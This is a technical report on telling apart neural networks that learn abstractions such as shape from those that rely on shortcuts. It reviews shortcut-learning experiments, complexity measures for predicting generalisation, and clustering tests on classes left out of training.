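# Measuring whether neural networks learn abstractions

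## What counts as an abstraction, and why test accuracy cannot show one

A neural network that labels photographs correctly may have learned the concept behind each label, such as the shape of a cat, or it may have learned surface features that usually accompany the concept, such as fur or a living-room floor. Both kinds of network can get the same score on the usual tests. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have proposed many methods for telling them apart, mostly for image networks.

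A deep network is a stack of layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up in many combinations and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer processes in the same way with its own weights. For a given image, all the activations in one layer form a vector, which researchers call the layer's representation of the image, or its embedding. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes early visualisation studies that found simple visual features in the lower layers and more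 complex patterns further up.

The weights start at random values, and training changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a training set of labelled images. Researchers hold back other labelled images as a test set. A network generalises if it labels these new images correctly, and the generalisation gap is its test error minus its training error. Both sets usually come from a random split of one collection, so they share a distribution. Many current models first go through pretraining, a long round of training on a large general collection, before being applied to a particular task. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models pretrained on collections of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples to match images with text.

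In this report, an abstraction is a variable, such as shape, number or sameness, that a network treats alike across inputs that differ in other ways. The idea owes much to neuroscience. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna describes abstraction as finding a feature that a number of examples share, so that knowledge of old examples carries over to new ones. A group of neurons could do this by discarding everything else about the examples, but then it could represent only one such variable. Benna's abstract describes representations that hold several at once. A network with an abstraction of shape can therefore also represent colour, as long as it treats squareness the same way whatever the colour is.

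A surface statistic is a low-level regularity of the data, such as texture, colour or frequency content, that correlates with the label but does not define it. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used this notion to explain why the image networks of the time scored extremely well on test sets, yet could give a wrong label with high confidence after changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. They proposed that a network can generalise well either by capturing the abstractions in the data or by relying on superficial cues that the training and test sets happen to share. Photographs have strong statistical regularities, so a random split leaves many such cues in both sets.

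A shortcut is a decision rule based on surface statistics that succeeds on the usual test set and fails when those statistics change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists three in use: a feature that works on ordinary test data and fails on shifted data, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The definition above follows the first, which an experiment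 can check directly.

### Red and blue, squares and circles

Suppose a network must tell squares from circles, and every shape is red or blue. In the training set, 95 per cent of the squares are red and 95 per cent of the circles are blue. The network could learn a shape rule, which depends only on the outline, or a colour rule, which labels anything red a square and anything blue a circle. On a test set of 1,000 squares and 1,000 circles with the same colour proportions, the two rules score as follows.

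| Test images | Number | Correct under the colour rule | Correct under the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Blue squares | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Blue circles | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Red circles | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 2,000 (100%) |

The colour rule and the shape rule give the same answers on 1,900 images. They differ only on the blue squares and red circles, where the colour rule scores zero and the shape rule scores 100 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and shape, the colour rule would drop to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

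A score of 95 per cent does not by itself show that a network uses the colour rule, either. A network that goes by shape but errs on one image in twenty, whatever the colour, also gets 1,900 right. It would get about 95 of the 100 rare images right, while the colour rule gets none. The generalisation gap is no more informative, because the colour rule is wrong on 5 per cent of both the training and the test images, so its gap is zero.

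Changing the colour proportions between training and testing produces a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the test data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. Recolouring the shapes is a covariate shift because blue squares become common but the correct label for them is still "square". The test is fair because anyone who knows what a square is can pass it without new information.

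The photographic counterpart of this example is Waterbirds, a widely used dataset made by pasting cut-out pictures of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) counts 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would therefore label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95 per cent. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), standard training gave an accuracy of only 60 per cent on the minority group. A pure background rule would have scored zero there, so the network was probably using some mixture of bird and background. Real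 networks often mix rules in this way, which the example with two separate rules does not show.

### Stars, moons and what training tends to find

Geirhos and colleagues made the problem widely familiar with a simple demonstration. They generated 4,000 training images, half with a star and half with a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. They then trained a fully connected network of three layers, in which each unit receives every number from the layer below. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and did well on new images with the same arrangement. The appendix to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reports that accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent when the stars and moons could appear anywhere. The network had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes.

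A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, scored 100 per cent on both sets. This design makes location hard to use, especially because this network averaged its results over all positions before the final step. But the perfect score does not show that the network learned shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that at least three rules solve the original task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller than the stars. Randomizing the positions makes the location rule fail but does not change the pixel count. To rule out pixel counting, an experimenter would also have to vary the size of the shapes. A test on shifted data rules out only the shortcuts that the shift disrupts, so experimenters have to identify possible shortcuts in advance.

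When several rules fit the training data equally well, the data do not determine which one a network learns. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on simple drawn objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on the combinations missing from training. In all three, predictions followed colour almost without exception. On the other features, a fully connected network and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches) did no better than guessing, while a convolutional network learned a little of each. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave much the same ranking of the features. Their explanation is that far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a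 simple one.

The order of the training data matters too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with four shapes and four textures, in which shape was the label and texture was a strong but imperfect predictor of it. A small convolutional network scored 89.4 per cent on images where texture and shape matched and 5.6 per cent where they conflicted. Guessing among four labels would give 25 per cent, so the network was relying on texture. An otherwise similar network that saw random textures first scored 87.7 per cent on the matching images and 81.2 per cent on the conflicting ones. Accuracy on the matching images, which is the ordinary test, was therefore nearly the same for both networks and slightly lower for the one that had learned shape.

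Even with pretraining on billions of images, models with similar test accuracy can differ widely on particular groups of images. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on UrbanCars, a set of composite images. UrbanCars shows city and country cars against urban or rural backgrounds, next to a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. This makes eight groups, and each model is scored by its accuracy on the group it handles worst. Two models with ImageNet scores of 83.1 and 83.0 per cent had worst-group accuracies of 86.4 and 31.2 per cent. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy, but on UrbanCars the correlation was only 0.05. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy, at 0.41. A low worst-group score does not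 prove that the background is to blame, since a model that called nearly every car a truck would also fail some group.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result just as well, a maxim adapted from comparative psychology. They add that networks may well have such abilities. The maxim only requires whoever claims such an ability to provide evidence beyond a test score.

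### Generalising, encoding and using

Discussions of what a network "knows" often conflate three claims. The first is that the network generalises, meaning it labels new inputs correctly. The second is that it encodes a concept, meaning someone can read the concept from its activations. The third is that it uses the concept, meaning that changing the encoded concept changes the output as predicted.

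Generalising, encoding shape and using shape do not entail one another. A network can generalise without encoding or using shape, because colour alone is enough for 95 per cent accuracy. It can encode shape without using it or generalising, because its last layer may draw on other activations and give wrong labels. It can use shape without generalising, because its output may depend on shape in the wrong way. It can also use shape without encoding it in a form that a simple readout recovers, because the output may depend on shape through activations that are hard to decipher.

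Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, distinguish precisely between encoding and use. If a representation consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier outputs the sign of Z, then M can be read off without error, yet changing M never alters the output. In the coloured-shapes example, M would be the shape and Z the colour. They test for use with an intervention, setting M to one value and then another and checking whether the distribution of outputs differs. For shape, this means redrawing a red square as a red circle and changing nothing else.

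Su and Zhang also split what this report calls encoding into two parts: whether the information is present, and whether a given kind of readout can recover it. If a representation stores only the square of M, and M is as likely to be negative as positive, it carries information about M but has lost the sign. No readout can then predict M with lower squared error than always answering zero. Less extreme cases are common. For example, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple linear readout could find it. They also note that scholars disagree about whether an unused internal state should be called a "representation". In this field, the word usually refers to the activations, whether or not they are used.

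In practice, as well as in constructed examples, a system can contain information it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues point to work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. They cite a similar finding for language models, which can encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their training task did not require. It may also matter which layers are examined. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) attributes shortcut learning to the whole network, with shallow layers mostly helping to encode the misleading feature and deep layers mostly contributing to the loss of the intended one.

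Inferring encoding from use seems safer than the reverse, since a network can hardly use information it does not have, but that information can be hard to find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network classified both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations and the complex one for about 5 per cent, so an analyst who looked only at the strongest patterns would have missed half of what the network did. As a limiting case, the paper mentions homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, so that every step uses information that nobody without the key can easily read.

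Different kinds of evidence address the three claims. For generalisation, researchers compute complexity measures, which are numbers calculated from a trained network and its training data that they hope will predict its test performance. They also test networks on classes and combinations left out of training, on images altered in surface appearance but not content, and on tasks that depend on a relation or rule, such as whether two shapes are the same. For encoding, they train linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a chosen concept from a layer's activations, and use methods that list a network's concepts without choosing them beforehand. They also measure the geometry of representations. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses the same red and blue squares and circles, and measures how closely the step from circle to square points in the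 same direction for both colours, a quantity called the parallelism score. For use, researchers change or remove something inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted.

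## Predicting generalisation from the trained network and its training data

Testing a network on new labelled images shows how well it generalises, but Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that this gives little insight into why the network succeeds. Complexity measures are meant to provide that insight, and a lower value should go with a smaller generalisation gap. A reliable measure would identify a property that makes networks generalise, and that property might be related to abstraction.

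An experiment from 2016 shows why the generalisation gap needs explaining. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks could reach almost zero training error on images with random labels (recounted in Natekar and Sharma, 2020, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*). A random label has nothing to do with its image, so the network can only memorise the pairs. If there are ten equally common classes, it will label new images correctly one time in ten, and its generalisation gap will be about 90 percentage points. Networks of the same kind trained on the true labels also reach almost zero training error, but they label most new images correctly. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage memorising, did not stop the networks from fitting the random labels.

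This result is hard to explain with classical learning theory, which attributes generalisation to a limit on what a learner can fit. The best-known measure of that limit is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A class with a small VC dimension cannot memorise many random labels, so a function from that class that fits a large training set has probably captured a real pattern. A modern network can memorise its whole training set, which makes the classical bounds vacuous, meaning that they don't rule out an error as high as guessing would give. Telling a network that memorised from one that learned a pattern therefore requires a measure other than the network's size.

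### Four measures of complexity

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) collects more than 40 candidate measures for predicting generalisation. Most belong to a few families, and the four definitions below follow the paper's.

The path norm measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input made entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs:

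path norm = Σⱼ f(1; w²)ⱼ

Here f(1; w²)ⱼ is the j-th output of the network with squared weights. If a network is a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, its path norm is 4 × 9 = 36. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes neither the function nor the path norm, but it raises the sum of squared weights from 13 to about 400. A measure of generalisation should not change when the function stays the same, so the path norm is a better candidate than the sum of squared weights.

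The margin describes how clearly the correct label wins. For an image x with correct label y, it is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other:

γ(x) = s(x, y) − max over j ≠ y of s(x, j)

If a cat photograph scores 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the runner-up, its margin is 3. Jiang and colleagues take the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set as the network's margin γ, and use 1/γ² as the complexity measure, so wider margins mean lower complexity. The measure is easy to lower artificially, because doubling the weights of the last layer would double every margin without changing any predicted label.

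A network is at a sharp minimum of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, if small changes to its weights cause many errors on the training set. If errors stay rare, the minimum is flat. One measure of sharpness finds the largest fraction α for which training error stays at or below 10 per cent under the worst combination of changes, where each weight w may move by up to α|w|. The score is 1/α², so a network that tolerates changes of 20 per cent scores 25, and one that tolerates only 5 per cent scores 400.

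A PAC-Bayes bound turns a similar idea into a guarantee. It needs a distribution P over possible weights, chosen before seeing the data, and a distribution Q chosen afterwards, usually the trained weights plus random noise. For m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

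The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If P is centred on the starting weights w₀ and Q on the trained weights w, both with noise of standard deviation σ, the divergence equals ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². At a flat minimum, σ can be large without causing training errors, which makes the divergence small. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, a divergence of 5,000 gives a square root of about 0.22, so test error is at most 22 percentage points above training error. If the divergence is 500,000, the square root is about 2.2, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

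### Scoring a measure on four networks

Most measures do not directly predict the size of the generalisation gap, so researchers usually ask whether a measure ranks networks correctly. Suppose four networks differ in depth and in learning rate, the size of each training step.

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Complexity measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | low | 30 | 12% |
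| B | 4 | high | 40 | 10% |
| C | 8 | low | 10 | 8% |
| D | 8 | high | 20 | 5% |

Four networks make six pairs. Ranked by which network is worse, four pairs have the same order under the measure and the gap (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), and two have opposite orders (A and B, C and D). Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of pairs with the same order minus the number with opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure ranks in the wrong order, here 2/6 or 0.33.

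The correlation is positive only because the measure tracks depth. When only depth changes, the measure is right for both pairs (A and C, B and D), so its sign-error is 0. When only the learning rate changes, it is wrong for both pairs, so its sign-error is 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute τ separately for changes in each training setting and call the average Ψ. In the example, Ψ is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero. Another option is to report the worst case, which here is a sign-error of 1.

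### What the large comparisons found

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks covered every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each. Repeat runs and networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap.

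| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes, with P centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness did best, with a τ of 0.484, which means that it put about 74 per cent of pairs in the right order. The spectral measure, which is based on how much each layer can stretch its input, put most pairs in the wrong order. It comes from a proven bound, but a bound can be so loose that changes in it don't predict changes in the error.

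The path norm's τ of 0.373 is only slightly higher than the 0.362 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure based only on network depth and otherwise random. The path norm does better on Ψ, where the depth-only measure gets 0.11, but its correlation was 0.934 for changes in depth and only 0.049 for changes in learning rate.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction, so they looked for the settings in which each measure failed. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four. For each comparison, they ran both settings with ten random seeds and calculated the sign-error over the 100 pairs of networks. They dropped comparisons where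 the difference in generalisation gap was too small to separate from noise. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because making these networks wider hardly changed how well they generalised.

All 24 measures failed this test. Each had a sign-error of 1 on at least one comparison, meaning it predicted the wrong direction every time. This is a severe standard, since one bad comparison is enough to fail, and some measures did well on most of them. But when only depth changed, many measures were wrong in most comparisons. One flatness measure derived from PAC-Bayes predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data, although some based on weight norms grew with more data while the generalisation gap shrank.

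Dziugaite and colleagues use a simpler learner, the linear classifier, to explain how a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. The classifier multiplies its input by a weight vector and uses the sign of the result, so doubling the vector changes no decision. Yet a valid bound on its error contains the vector's length. The bound is useful for a support vector machine, which picks the shortest vector that separates the classes by a fixed margin, because the length then reflects how far apart the classes are. The length stops indicating how easy the problem is when something else affects it, such as rescaling the vector after training, which leaves the error unchanged.

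In 2020 the NeurIPS conference hosted a public competition on predicting generalisation. The organisers hoped that a robust and general measure would lead to a better understanding of how deep networks behave on unseen data (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). Measures were scored using conditional mutual information, which is how much information a measure's ranking of the networks gives about their ranking by generalisation gap, once the training settings are known. A score of zero means that it gives none. The score ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the reverse order scores as well as one that ranks them correctly.

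Natekar and Sharma won with a measure that looks at hidden activations as well as behaviour. They reasoned that a network which generalises should represent objects of one class similarly and keep the classes apart. To quantify this they used the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of clustering. For two classes i and j, it computes

(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

where S is the typical distance of a class's activations from their centre and M is the distance between the two centres. If squares and circles each scatter by 1 around centres that are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Tighter or more distant clusters lower it. The full index combines these ratios over all pairs of classes.

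Natekar and Sharma multiplied the index by the network's error on mixed training images. They made each mixed image by averaging two images with the same label, pixel by pixel, and measured how often the network failed to give it that label. Mixing also helps to expose memorised labels. If the network has memorised the label "cat" for a picture of a dog, it will probably not give that label to the average of that picture and a picture of a real cat.

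The product scored 43.99, 12.59, 9.24 and 25.86 on the four final tasks, an average of 22.92. Natekar and Sharma's two other entries, both based on margins, averaged 13.93 and 9.29. But the winning measure scored 0.00 on the public CIFAR-10 task, so it was far from the general measure the organisers had hoped for. It is also weaker evidence about abstraction than its design suggests. For networks of unknown architecture, Natekar and Sharma computed the clustering index on the first layer to make different designs easier to compare, but they say that early layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes.

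Gastpar and colleagues then asked whether a better bound was possible. They considered bounds that depend only on the training set and the trained network, and called a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution of data. They proved that no such bound exists when the network is large relative to its training set. If a class of functions has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the true error must sometimes be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more. These failures occur for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

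The random-label experiment makes the theorem easier to accept. If a network can fit any labels, its fit to the training set is compatible with many possible sets of correct labels for unseen images. The network's answers on those images would be right under some of these sets and mostly wrong under others. The bound is computed only from the network and the training set, so its value is the same in both cases.

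A bound that takes the learning algorithm into account can avoid this result, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit on such bounds too. If an algorithm learns certain rich classes of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. They conclude that researchers should look for bounds specific to particular algorithms and kinds of data, though they acknowledge that others may interpret the theorems differently. The theorems do not rule out measures that only rank networks, because a loose bound can still rank them correctly.

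### Measures that move when the error does not

Recent work has found that even the ranking can depend on minor details of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training shift them drastically while the network's performance stays about the same. They propose a fragility audit, which mainly involves changing one training setting, changing the difficulty of the data, and continuing to train after the network has fitted every training image.

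The first check used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another popular optimiser, at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as training images were added. Test error barely differed between the three setups.

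The path norm was no more stable over time. After the network had fitted every training image, the norm kept rising under Adam and slowly fell under gradient descent. It was also an inconsistent measure of task difficulty. As Zhang and Louis replaced more training labels with wrong ones, the norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

One reason is that training can change the scale of a deep network's weights without changing its function, as with the rescaled linear classifier. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, so multiplying the weights that feed them by a constant has no effect on the output. Zhang and Louis proved that, in a fully scale-invariant network, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights.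 In an experiment on handwritten digits, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude under such schedules, while test error hardly changed.

They took pairs of networks with nearly equal test error and calculated the typical factor by which each measure differed between the two. When the errors were within 2 percentage points, the factor was about 3.2 for the path norm, 1.7 for a standard PAC-Bayes measure, and only 1.1 for a PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight. This gives some support to researchers who blame crude versions of the measures rather than the whole approach. But a stable measure can still be a bad predictor. The number of weights is perfectly stable, since training does not change it, yet it was one of the measures that correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction in the 2019 comparison.

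Another objection is that the choice of optimiser affects which function a network learns, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, but say that a measure should respond when the predictions change, not when only the scale of the weights changes.

As a benchmark they use a bound that ignores the trained weights altogether. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights would label the whole training set S correctly. For two classes, n training examples and a network that fits them all, the test error ε satisfies

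−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)] / (n − 1)

where δ and η are small allowances for an unlucky training set and an unlucky choice of network. P(S) is known as the marginal likelihood. If many settings of the weights fit the data, P(S) is relatively large and the bound is low.

With 10,000 examples and δ and η both set to 0.01, a P(S) of e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ makes the right-hand side about 0.20, so the bound on test error is about 18 per cent. If the labels are replaced with coin flips, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and a random network produces any given one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on average. At that value of P(S), the bound is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Unlike the VC dimension, P(S) can distinguish true labels from random ones on the same network.

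The bound also did well in the audit, where it correctly ranked three image collections by difficulty, with digits easiest, then clothing, then CIFAR-10. The standard PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same value for all three. On digits, a fully connected network had a test error of about 3 per cent and a bound of 14.2 per cent. Neither changed when Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network. When they shuffled the pixels in a way that destroyed the pattern, test error rose to about 50 per cent and the bound to 53.2 per cent.

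The bound cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another, because P(S) depends on the network's design and training set, not on how the network was trained. Zhang and Louis calculate P(S) with a Gaussian process, which approximates an infinitely wide network. This leaves out feature learning, in which a real network adapts its internal features to the data. The bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training set, which may differ from the function that training finds.

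### When a shortcut generalises

Even a perfect complexity measure would not show that a network had learned an abstraction. These measures predict the gap between performance on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, where a shortcut also succeeds. The rule that separates squares from circles by colour has a gap of zero, so a measure that gave it the best possible score would be correct.

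Several of the measures would give the colour rule a high score. The overall margin is the 10th percentile of the training margins, so the 5 per cent of images that the rule gets wrong need not affect it. The error on mixed images would also be low, because two squares picked at random from the training set are both red about 90 per cent of the time. Their average is then another red image, which the colour rule labels a square.

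A large network would probably classify those exceptions correctly, because it can memorise them, as the random-label experiment showed. A network that relied on colour and memorised every blue square and red circle in the training set would have a training error of zero and a test error of about 5 per cent. That gap of 5 percentage points would look respectable in any of the comparisons above, but the network's error could be close to 50 per cent on test images with equal numbers of each combination.

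The marginal-likelihood bound also has the same value for two networks of the same design trained on the same coloured shapes, even if one has learned shape and the other colour. P(S) counts every function that fits the training set, including any that implement a shortcut. If colour predicted the label perfectly, as in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, functions based on colour would help lower the bound, and the bound would hold for any test set in which colour and shape were paired as in training.

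## Measuring performance on classes and combinations left out of training

A random split puts the same classes and combinations of features in both the training set and the test set. Researchers can make the test harder by leaving some of these out of training. Some leave out whole classes and check whether the network's activations still distinguish them. Others leave out combinations, such as all blue squares, while keeping blue circles and red squares. A network that identifies shapes by colour would then label the blue squares as circles.

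### Clustering classes the network has not seen

A classifier has no output for a class missing from its training set, so its outputs can't show whether it could distinguish that class from others. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, looked at the activations instead. They fine-tuned seven networks pretrained on ImageNet (continued their training on a new task) to identify which calligrapher drew a Chinese character. The dataset contained over 100,000 small images of characters by 20 calligraphers. They fine-tuned on 15 of the calligraphers and held out the other five.

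Their measure is a separability index. For each layer, they collected the activations for 500 images by each held-out calligrapher. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. K-means gets no labels, so it finds the five calligraphers only if their images already form separate clusters. Gerritz and colleagues scored the match between clusters and calligraphers with normalised mutual information (NMI), and took the score of the best layer as the network's index:

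NMI = 2 I(K; C) / [H(K) + H(C)]

H(K) and H(C) are the entropies of the clusters and the true classes, which measure how unpredictable an image's cluster and class are. I(K; C) is the mutual information, or how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose k-means sorts ten tulips and ten roses into two clusters.

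| | Tulips | Roses |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Cluster 2 | 2 | 8 |

The clusters and the classes each divide the images in half, so both entropies are 1 bit. Unrelated clusters would put 25 per cent of the images in each cell, but here two cells hold 40 per cent each and two hold 10 per cent. The mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

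and NMI is 2 × 0.28 / 2 = 0.28. This is a demanding scale, since 80 per cent of the flowers are in the cluster where their own class dominates.

The calligraphy networks had the following scores.

| Network | Test accuracy, 15 training classes | Index, training classes | Index, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Swin | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
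| PViT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| CvT | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| PoolFormer | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

PoolFormer and ConvNeXtV2 were equally accurate, but PoolFormer separated the new calligraphers much better. During fine-tuning, test accuracy kept rising while the index sometimes levelled off or fell. The best layer was often an intermediate one, and its depth varied between designs.

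Gerritz and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor predictor of this kind of generalisation, but their data support only the narrower claim that equally accurate networks can generalise differently. They trained every network to an accuracy of about 95 per cent or more, which left very little variation in accuracy to compare with the index. Taking the best layer also inflates the index, because the labels of the held-out images are used to choose that layer. The final layers, which produce the network's answers, may separate the same classes less well.

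### When clustering and a linear classifier disagree

In a longer study from the same year, the three researchers applied the index to six networks using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Swin, a type of vision transformer, had an accuracy of 0.95 on its training classes but an index of 0.04 on the held-out ones. The standard vision transformer, ViT, had an accuracy of 0.97 and an index of 0.26. With five equally common classes and evenly spread errors, an index of 0.26 means that about 62 per cent of images are in the right cluster, and 0.04 means about 35 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

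A linear classifier trained on Swin's activations labelled the held-out classes with an accuracy of 0.67, even though the index alone indicated that Swin had learned almost nothing that carried over to them. The same test gave 0.90 for ViT.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 10 for a bright photograph and −10 for a dark one, and the second is 1 for a tulip and −1 for a rose. Half the photographs of each flower are bright. K-means minimizes the squared distances from points to their cluster centres. This squared distance is 1 for every point if the photographs are split by brightness, and 100 if they are split by flower. K-means therefore splits them by brightness, and the NMI with the flower labels is zero. A linear classifier trained on labelled tulips and roses can ignore the first activation and classify every flower correctly.

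K-means tests whether the held-out classes are the most prominent grouping in a layer, while a linear classifier tests whether they can be separated with the help of labels. The second test is easier because the classifier trains on labelled examples of the held-out classes, which were left out of only the network's training. Interpreting the classifier's score also requires controls that measure how much the classifier learned by itself.

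Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, found the same effect in large pretrained networks. They generated images that each show one to ten objects of the same shape, colour and texture. These three properties and the number of objects each take ten values and vary independently, so the images can be sorted in four equally valid ways. They ran k-means on the networks' activations and matched each cluster to a class to give the highest accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of roughly 10 per cent.

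| Network | Shape | Colour | Texture | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| MAE | 13.5% | 64.7% | 15.1% | 13.9% |

DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, sorted the test images almost perfectly by shape but barely better than chance by any other property. Vaze and colleagues note that no network could score well on every property, because k-means produces only one grouping. They then removed the directions in which the activations varied most and ran k-means again. For MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, removing three directions raised the shape score almost sevenfold. MAE had already encoded shape, but colour had dominated the original clusters.

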